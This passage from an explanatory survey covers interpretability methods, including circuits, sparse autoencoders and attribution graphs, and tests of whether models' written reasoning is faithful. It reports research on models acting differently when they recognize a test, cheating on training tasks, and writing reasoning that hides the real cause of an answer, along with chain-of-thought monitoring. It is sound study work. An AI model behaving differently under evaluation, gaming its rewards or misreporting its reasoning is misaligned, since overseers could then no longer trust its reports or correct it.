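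Some newer papers prove further limits and propose ways around them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no single ranking can order all the features, stay the same from one model to the next, and be faithful to each model. This is because two equally good models may rank such features in opposite orders. The paper proposes averaging over many models, which gives a stable account of what the data support but no longer describes the particular model a hospital is using. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it scores groups instead. In the warning model, a score of 1 for the pair of findings would be less misleading than 0.5 for each.

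Other researchers want explanations to come with guarantees. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down what the model might do, beyond what the prediction already reveals. The gradient of a decision tree fails this test because a tree's output is constant within each region. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere for every tree, and reporting it tells the user nothing. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for explanations such as "the bank would have approved the loan with a higher income". Such a statement reveals nothing about the model's other decisions without a guarantee of stability, which means roughly that similar applicants get the same answer. The proposed cards would state such guarantees next to the explanation, though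 someone would have to establish them first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a ten-item checklist for the same purpose, covering the reference, the path from it to the real input, and how the method represents a missing feature.

The problem of unfamiliar deletions may have a more practical solution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains a model on texts with parts masked out, so that masked text is no longer unfamiliar. The paper counts an attribution as faithful only for a specified kind of change, and only if the scores predict the effects of that change within a specified margin and the model was trained on such changes. This makes a deletion test much easier to interpret, but it requires control over the training, which a hospital that buys a finished model doesn't have.

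## Tracing the steps inside a neural network

Input scores can show that a patient's pregnancy and high blood pressure both raised a model's output, but not whether the model combined the two into a diagnosis as an intermediate step or responded to each separately. To find out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace how a network's internal components depend on one another. Most of this work concerns language models.

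### Circuits

Nearly all language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The main components of a transformer are attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so any component can affect any later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for experiments, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections among them.

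A circuit is a small part of the network responsible for a particular behavior. In 2023, Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe this behavior as one of the first that anyone had reverse-engineered almost completely.

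Circuits built from single neurons are hard to interpret because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads concepts over several neurons. Suppose two neurons represent pregnancy as the activations (1, 0), headache as (0, 1) and a fracture as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both pregnancy and fractures, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which one the text mentions.

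### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. It works as follows:

1. Choose two similar inputs that lead to different outputs, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" (Austin) and the same sentence with Oakland (Sacramento).
2. Run the model on both and save the activations from the Dallas run.
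3. Run the Oakland sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves toward the Dallas answer.

Suppose the measure is the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento", and the results are these:

| Run | Score difference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas sentence | 4.0 | 100% |
| Oakland sentence | −2.0 | 0% |
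| Oakland, with component A from the Dallas run | 2.5 | 75% |
| Oakland, with component B from the Dallas run | −1.7 | 5% |
| Oakland, with both A and B from the Dallas run | 3.1 | 85% |

The two sentences' scores differ by 6 points. Copying component A moves the score by 4.5 points, or 75% of that gap, so A carries most of the information about which state is meant. Researchers can score a whole circuit the same way by copying all its connections at once. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, looked for the smallest circuit that scored at least 85%.

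Copying in the other direction, from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, tests whether the model needs the component. The two directions can give different results. In the earlier warning model, copying one finding into a healthy patient's run turns the warning on, but removing that finding from a patient with both findings leaves the warning on.

Patching requires a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. One popular method applies integrated gradients to internal components. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient, averaged along a path between the two inputs. Another method uses layer-wise relevance propagation.

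### How reliable are circuits?

A component can produce a network's entire output and still seem useless in an ablation test, because another component takes over when it is disabled. Suppose the output is the sum of two units, *a* and *b*, where *b* = ReLU(1 − *a*). Normally *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from *a*. If a researcher sets *a* to 0, *b* rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy a name, backup heads did much of the copying.

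Results also depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit, just as deletion tests on photos depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. The usual choices are zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated searches had found for four tasks. It counted a circuit as better if it matched the full model's answer more often on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the worse circuit had the higher standard faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's.

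Geng and colleagues explain that replacing the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 of the misranked pairs, the ranking reversed in 96. They had selected these pairs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the overall problem has this cause. For a task about comparing years, the error rate among edited versions of a known circuit was 4.4% when the replacement activations came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. Their own standard also has a weakness, because they measured agreement with the full model while replacing everything outside the circuit. A circuit that matches more of the full model's answers may also match its probabilities less closely, so these reversals don't prove that the score chose the wrong mechanism. Still, they show that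 a small difference in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

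Li and Subramani tested whether a model uses the same parts across examples of a task, and whether those parts are specific to that task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. In circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half the examples. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. In circuits made of single neurons, the parts recurred much less but were more specific to the task, with corresponding figures of 3.9% and 29.4 points.

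A doctor would learn very little from being told that a block was "in the circuit" for a diagnosis, because that block may be necessary for almost everything the model does. The circuit found also depended heavily on the search method. When two methods were used to find the circuit for the same task, only 23% of the components found by either were found by both, while one of the methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%.

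### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It has many more features than the layer has neurons. In its basic form, training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where x is the layer's activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and aᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is never negative. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

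In the earlier example, the fracture has activations (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder could reconstruct them exactly with a pregnancy feature at 0.6 and a headache feature at 0.8, for a total activation of 1.4. It could instead learn a fracture feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and set it to 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.14 with the two separate features and 0.10 with the fracture feature, so training favors the fracture feature.

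The penalty also leads to a slightly imperfect reconstruction. Lowering the fracture feature from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. The method therefore produces some error even when the autoencoder has a feature for every concept in the input.

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Features can be narrower than the concepts people have in mind. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Using features instead of neurons also hasn't clearly produced better circuits. In a preliminary test on one model, Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

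### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output and which other features they acted through. Ameisen and colleagues developed the version described here at Anthropic. They used transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. Transcoders have a similar loss but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In their design, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

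Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a substitute model made of features that people can try to label. On its own, the substitute only roughly matches the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had excluded prompts where the original was very confident.

Researchers therefore correct the substitute for each prompt they study. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The corrected substitute reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms don't carry over to other inputs.

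The graph contains the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the weight between them in the corrected substitute. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph divides credit exactly at every step. An error term has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there.

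Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduced the explained behavior by about 20%, and then grouped related features by hand.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer "36+59=" with 95 without writing any steps. In the attribution graph, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit:

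- On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to one for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair, which leads to one for sums ending in 5.

The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorized addition table, so the researchers call it a lookup feature. Neither path is enough alone, because one gives only a rough sum, 92, and the other gives only the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

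In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The model did combine the 6 with the 9, as it said, but the graph shows no carrying, and the tens digit came from the rough path. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process.

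To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9 and the original tens digit. This fits the graph well. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the pattern isn't perfect.

The same lookup feature was also active when the model was completing an academic citation and predicted 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model was in effect adding 36 to 59. Swapping in the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

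Addition is an unusually favorable case because researchers can plot what a feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they relied on example texts alone, they mislabeled some features, such as one for 6 + 9 that they took to be for sums ending in 5. Labels are probably less accurate for vaguer subjects, where they can't be checked this completely. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest description of the calculation, which concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark describes in terms of remainders.

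### Testing a graph on the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that an attribution graph explains the substitute model first, and the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. It compares the substitute to a laboratory animal that a biologist studies to understand another organism. The interventions therefore matter, because researchers choose the features from the substitute but measure the effect on the original.

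The Dallas sentence provides a convincing example of such a test. Its graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from the Oakland sentence, the model output "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

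These tests have limits. Researchers often have to push features far beyond their normal activations. Making the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, for example, took six times the normal strength. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement with the graph is guaranteed, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

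A more systematic check compared the influence of one feature on another, as shown in the graph, with the actual effect on the second feature of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72. One layer after a change, the substitute and the original responded similarly, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

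### A medical example

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model to name one other symptom to ask about, and it named visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy).

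The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

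This information, which input scores can't provide, could show a doctor that the model's steps included a diagnosis, and which alternative it would have switched to. But this was one textbook case in a general-purpose model, and a harder case was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether that was why the model suggested it. They warn that their results don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

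### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was an informal judgment of their own method, and their published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those examples, the graph captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

Many failures come from the copied attention patterns. When the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had taken the "B" from the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

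Error terms can also hide the important steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders do worst on unusual inputs like this one, which are often the inputs investigators most want to understand. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off a feature that would have made it decline.

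The graphs also take time to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues write that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, and that follow-up tests take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, and modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for openly available models. Free software has made the graphs easier to produce, but someone still has to interpret them.

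### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress with tasks that showed whether a method worked. The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious research, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behavior it now cared about, which involved large models, long chains of thought and complicated environments.

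The team's work on sparse autoencoders was an important reason for the change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its account of the decision, explains that the team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Better scores on this measure didn't show whether the features were useful. When the team tried practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't.

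In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Nanda's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed never to misbehave because it often recognized that it was being tested. Without needing a circuit, Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about tests and on prompts about real users, then subtracted that difference from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

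Supporters of the older program object to judging it by such tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods for understanding a model's internals require more resources than methods that ignore them, so direct competition favors methods that improve scores over methods that produce understanding. One reply to DeepMind's post adds that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, citing Newton and Darwin. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It doesn't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering will succeed with more time and thinks some researchers should continue, but it expects curiosity to draw more people to such work than its value justifies.

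DeepMind's argument is strongest when the goal is to change a model's behavior. Subtracting a direction from the activations can stop a behavior without explaining how the model produced it, but a doctor who wants to know why a model suggested a question needs that explanation. Attribution graphs sometimes provide an explanation that nobody had guessed. For the pregnant patient, a simpler tool could probably have detected preeclampsia in the model's activations, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

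## Step-by-step reasoning and self-explanations

A doctor who wants to know why a language model suggested a question can ask it, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Either takes seconds and requires no access to the model's activations. But a language model can write a convincing case for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. If it reasons before answering, the reasoning becomes part of the text from which it computes the answer. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the answer is already there and the explanation can't affect it. Write x for the question, c for the chain of thought, y for the answer and e for the later explanation:

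Reasoning first: c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

Explanation afterwards: y ~ M(· | x), then e ~ M(· | x, y)

The notation means that the model M draws the text on the left from the probabilities it computes given the text to the right of the bar.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, that the longest side is 13 cm, and that the sides add up to 30 cm. When it adds the sides, it can copy the 13 from the text it has already written. A model that answers "30" immediately has to compute everything in its activations. It could still write the same three steps as an explanation, but they might not resemble what it did, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 that played no part in its addition.

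Even when a model reasons before answering, its activations may strongly favor one answer before it writes a word, in which case the reasoning only leads up to a conclusion that was already likely. Asking for an explanation in the same prompt as the question can also affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such requests changed how often models were right.

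Training doesn't ensure that either kind of text is faithful. To train a model to reason, developers typically let it write a chain of thought and reward it if the final answer is correct. This reinforces any text that led to a correct answer, whether or not the text shows how the model got there. As Agarwal and colleagues pointed out, explanations written afterwards are shaped more by human writing and people's ratings. Raters can't see the computation, so they would give a textbook explanation the same high rating whether the model had used the textbook method or guessed.

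Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that self-explanations are unlikely to be real introspection, because the model generates them like any other text and has no information about how it made its prediction. This seems too strong. When a model explains its answer in the same conversation, its attention heads can read activations it computed for the question and answer, so some of that information is available. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) adds that the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so a model could in principle simulate its own decision. The small advantage that self-explanations had over other models' explanations in prediction tests suggests that models make some use of this, though ordinary training does little to reward it.

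### Planting a hint

Researchers can check reasoning against a known cause by putting the cause there themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual test, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a different option at random, say D, and ask again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
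3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to D, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), reported one of the first such experiments. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's group reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their reasoning argued in detail for the wrong answer and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

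Those models predate training models to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two newer models that had this training. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Other studies give very different figures for the same model. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks its specialized reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. The studies used different questions and hints, and the results also depend on what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* scored its results in two ways. A language model acting as judge gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while keyword search combined with another language model gave 82.6%. A rate of 25% or 39% is still good evidence that reasoning often omits a decisive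 cause, but it isn't a fixed property of the model.

Whether people learn that a hint was present can also depend on whether they read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93.0% of the time but never in its final answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it 99.3% of the time in its reasoning and 79.9% of the time in its final answers.

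Attribution graphs can sometimes show how a hint affected a model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem it couldn't solve and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, giving an answer of 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backward from the hint and picked 0.8 because that value would produce 4. Someone who read only the derivation would see an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm the hint.

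### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to find omissions in a model's reasoning. They can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by editing it and having the model answer from the edited text. They may stop the reasoning early, delete a step, insert a mistake or replace all of it with dots.

Suppose someone changes the long side of the triangle from 13 to 16 in the model's written steps. A model that relies on those steps should now answer 33. If it still answers 30, it must have found the long side some other way. If it answers 30 even when the steps are cut off after the first line, the later lines weren't necessary.

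*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early study of this kind. Barez and colleagues cite an example from it in which a model's reasoning about the square root of 144 includes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model still answered 12 when that step was deleted. Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning could become less faithful as models got larger, probably because a larger model can do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

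Arcuschin and colleagues documented chains of reasoning in which a model, without any intervention by researchers, made an error and later corrected it without comment. A chain might, for example, calculate a triangle's long side as 16 and then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. A careful reader can catch this because the text contradicts itself. Other cases are harder to spot. On difficult competition problems, models sometimes made a nonsensical leap and still reached the correct answer, presumably through reasoning they hadn't written down.

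Editing tests have the same weaknesses as ablation tests. The model may recompute the result of a deleted step, and edited text may change the answer just because it is unfamiliar. According to Barez and colleagues, how to tell whether an answer changed for this reason or because the step mattered is an open problem.

### Changing what the model calls decisive

When a model explains its answer afterward, researchers can't test the explanation by editing it, because the answer didn't depend on it. But if the explanation includes a claim about the input, they can change the input and see whether the claim holds. Madsen and colleagues tested three kinds of claim, in which the model edited the input so that its own answer would change, listed the words it couldn't answer without, or blacked out those words itself.

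In their example, Llama 2 rejects a résumé for a senior software job. The researchers ask it for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer to yes, and it replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. They submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, since in the original one the model might say yes only because of their request. The model says yes, so the explanation passes.

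The results varied so much that Madsen and colleagues advise against trusting self-explanations in general. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits were reliable only on film reviews, while lists of important words were reliable on two of the other three tasks. The most faithful kind of explanation also differed between models on the same task. On film reviews, it was edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. These are old and fairly weak models, so the rankings probably don't apply to current ones. But a user can't tell from the wording of an explanation which kind a model is good at.

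Passing the test also doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. The edited résumé shows that a computer science degree is enough for a yes, but not that the biology degree caused the no, since ten more years of programming experience might have changed the answer too. Failing is also ambiguous, because a differently worded request might have produced a correct explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. A model may still call a review positive after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. It may change its answer because of a missing comma, or give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. These are good reasons to repeat each test and measure how much harmless edits change the answer, but they don't make the tests useless. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that if a model attributes its answer to certain words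 and gives the same answer without them, that can count as evidence against the explanation.

### Four requirements and a thousand papers

Barez and colleagues combine these findings into a case against treating chain of thought as an explanation in its own right. They consider a chain faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They break this down into four requirements:

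- **Causal relevance.** Each step should make a difference. If the model would give the same answer after someone replaced a step with its opposite, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer should come from the reasoning. Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The answer then came from the planted line, whatever the other steps say.
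- **Completeness.** The chain should include every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps should meet the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required because a model can reason badly. If a model lowers its estimate of a patient's risk because the patient has asthma, a faithful chain of thought should include that bad step, and a developer would want to see it.

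Completeness is the hardest requirement to test. A hint test covers one cause that the researchers thought of, and a chain that mentions the hint may still omit other causes. According to the paper, omissions are to be expected because a transformer does many things in parallel, while text presents steps in sequence. A model dividing 24 by 3 may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognize it from the multiplication table and calculate it, but a written chain usually describes only one of these routes. The paper acknowledges that most of the evidence for this parallel processing comes from small models.

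Barez and colleagues examined how much researchers rely on written reasoning in the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts. They used GPT-4o to sort each paper, based on excerpts, into one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument that depended on the reasoning. In its classification, 21.7% of the papers relied on written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, so that some method or argument in them would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Another 15.2% only presented reasoning to readers as an explanation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37).

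The overall figure may be too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put 10 papers in the top two levels that the researcher placed lower, usually because the papers used written reasoning in their method without claiming that it explained anything. If the sample resembled the whole set, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so the researcher disagreed with nearly half of those labels. The paper reports extra automated and manual checks for medicine, robots, and law and finance, so the medical figure is probably more reliable, although 35 papers is a small number.

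### Can a chain leave out the hint and still be faithful?

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava replied to an earlier version of the paper from the same year. They argue that a hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes, and leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation false.

They first repeated the hint test on three small Llama and Gemma models. As in earlier work, at least 80% of the chains that accompanied a switched answer didn't mention the hint. They then tested the same chains in other ways. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in the setting with the largest effect. Another test was to adjust the model's parameters until it had unlearned one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changed. For the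 smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

These standards are lenient. A result of 20% means that replacing the other 80% of chains with dots would not change the answer. The unlearning test counts a whole chain as faithful if a single step passes, and applies only to questions that the model answers the same way without a chain.

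Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention it:

faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

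The researchers take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the score rises with k whenever any of the responses mention the hint. If 2 responses out of 10 mention it, the score is 0.20 for one response and 0.78 for five, even if those two mentioned it by chance. A doctor normally reads one response, so the score for k = 1 is the relevant one.

Their best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between prompts. Suppose these are the probabilities that a model gives the hinted answer:

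| Question | Reasoning | Probability of hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.35 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

Adding the hint to the question while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 0.25, which is the direct effect. Leaving the hint out of the question but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability by 0.35, which is the indirect effect. The real experiment used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Metadata that stated the answer acted mostly directly, while the black squares acted mostly through the reasoning. In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reasoning written with the metadata hint made the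 hinted answer less likely.

This refutes the idea that reasoning which omits a hint has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't make that reasoning a good explanation. Suppose a doctor types "I suspect a gallbladder problem" and the model writes a one-sided argument for gallbladder disease, then gives that diagnosis. The argument may have caused the diagnosis, and every sentence in it may be true, but the doctor would wrongly take it for an independent opinion. Barez and colleagues would call the chain unfaithful because it omits a critical cause, the doctor's suggestion. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete, but the doctor is misled under either description.

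Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness. They also report that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint in a chain had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. Their conclusions still held when they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

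### When written reasoning is most informative

Some tasks are too long for a model to complete in its activations alone. If it can't get the right answer without writing out intermediate results, the answer has to depend on the text. Following a planted hint, such as choosing D because a professor chose D, requires no intermediate steps, so hint tests may give too pessimistic a picture of reasoning on hard problems. Barez and colleagues list this argument among the objections to their position and cite work supporting it by Emmons and colleagues and by the evaluation organization METR.

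The same argument supports reading chains of thought to catch misconduct. A model that needs several steps to plan something harmful may have to write some of them down, and a monitor needs only one incriminating step, not a complete account of the computation. In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model's reasoning revealed that it was cheating on its training tasks.

The argument from necessity has limits, because a model can need to write something without needing to write those particular words. Pfau and colleagues trained models to solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve by first writing a row of dots, which provided more tokens to compute with but no information for a reader. In another study, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Both results come from special training, so they show what is possible but not how common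 it is. Newer models also solve more problems without visible reasoning, so the argument applies to fewer of their answers.

Barez and colleagues suggest measuring, for each task, how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. A hospital could start with a simple version of this test by running a model on the same cases with and without written reasoning. If the answers are equally good, the reasoning probably wasn't needed, and there is less reason to believe it shows how the model reached its answers.

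A reader can also treat a model's reasoning as an argument and assess it on its merits. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that a medical model list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check each piece of evidence against the patient's record without knowing what happened inside the model. This approach is limited by how much the doctor can check, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

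### Training models to give faithful reasoning

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithfulness, developers could try rewarding it directly. Tanneru and colleagues penalized inconsistencies during training, with partial success. On complex problems, their models often went back to giving plausible reasons that hadn't caused the answer.

Hase and Potts had more success, at least with planted cues, by rewarding reasoning that helped a second model predict what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely. This was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which relies on the model producing good reasoning by chance. The method doesn't discourage the model from using the cue,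 so a model may still defer to Stanford professors if it makes this clear in its reasoning.

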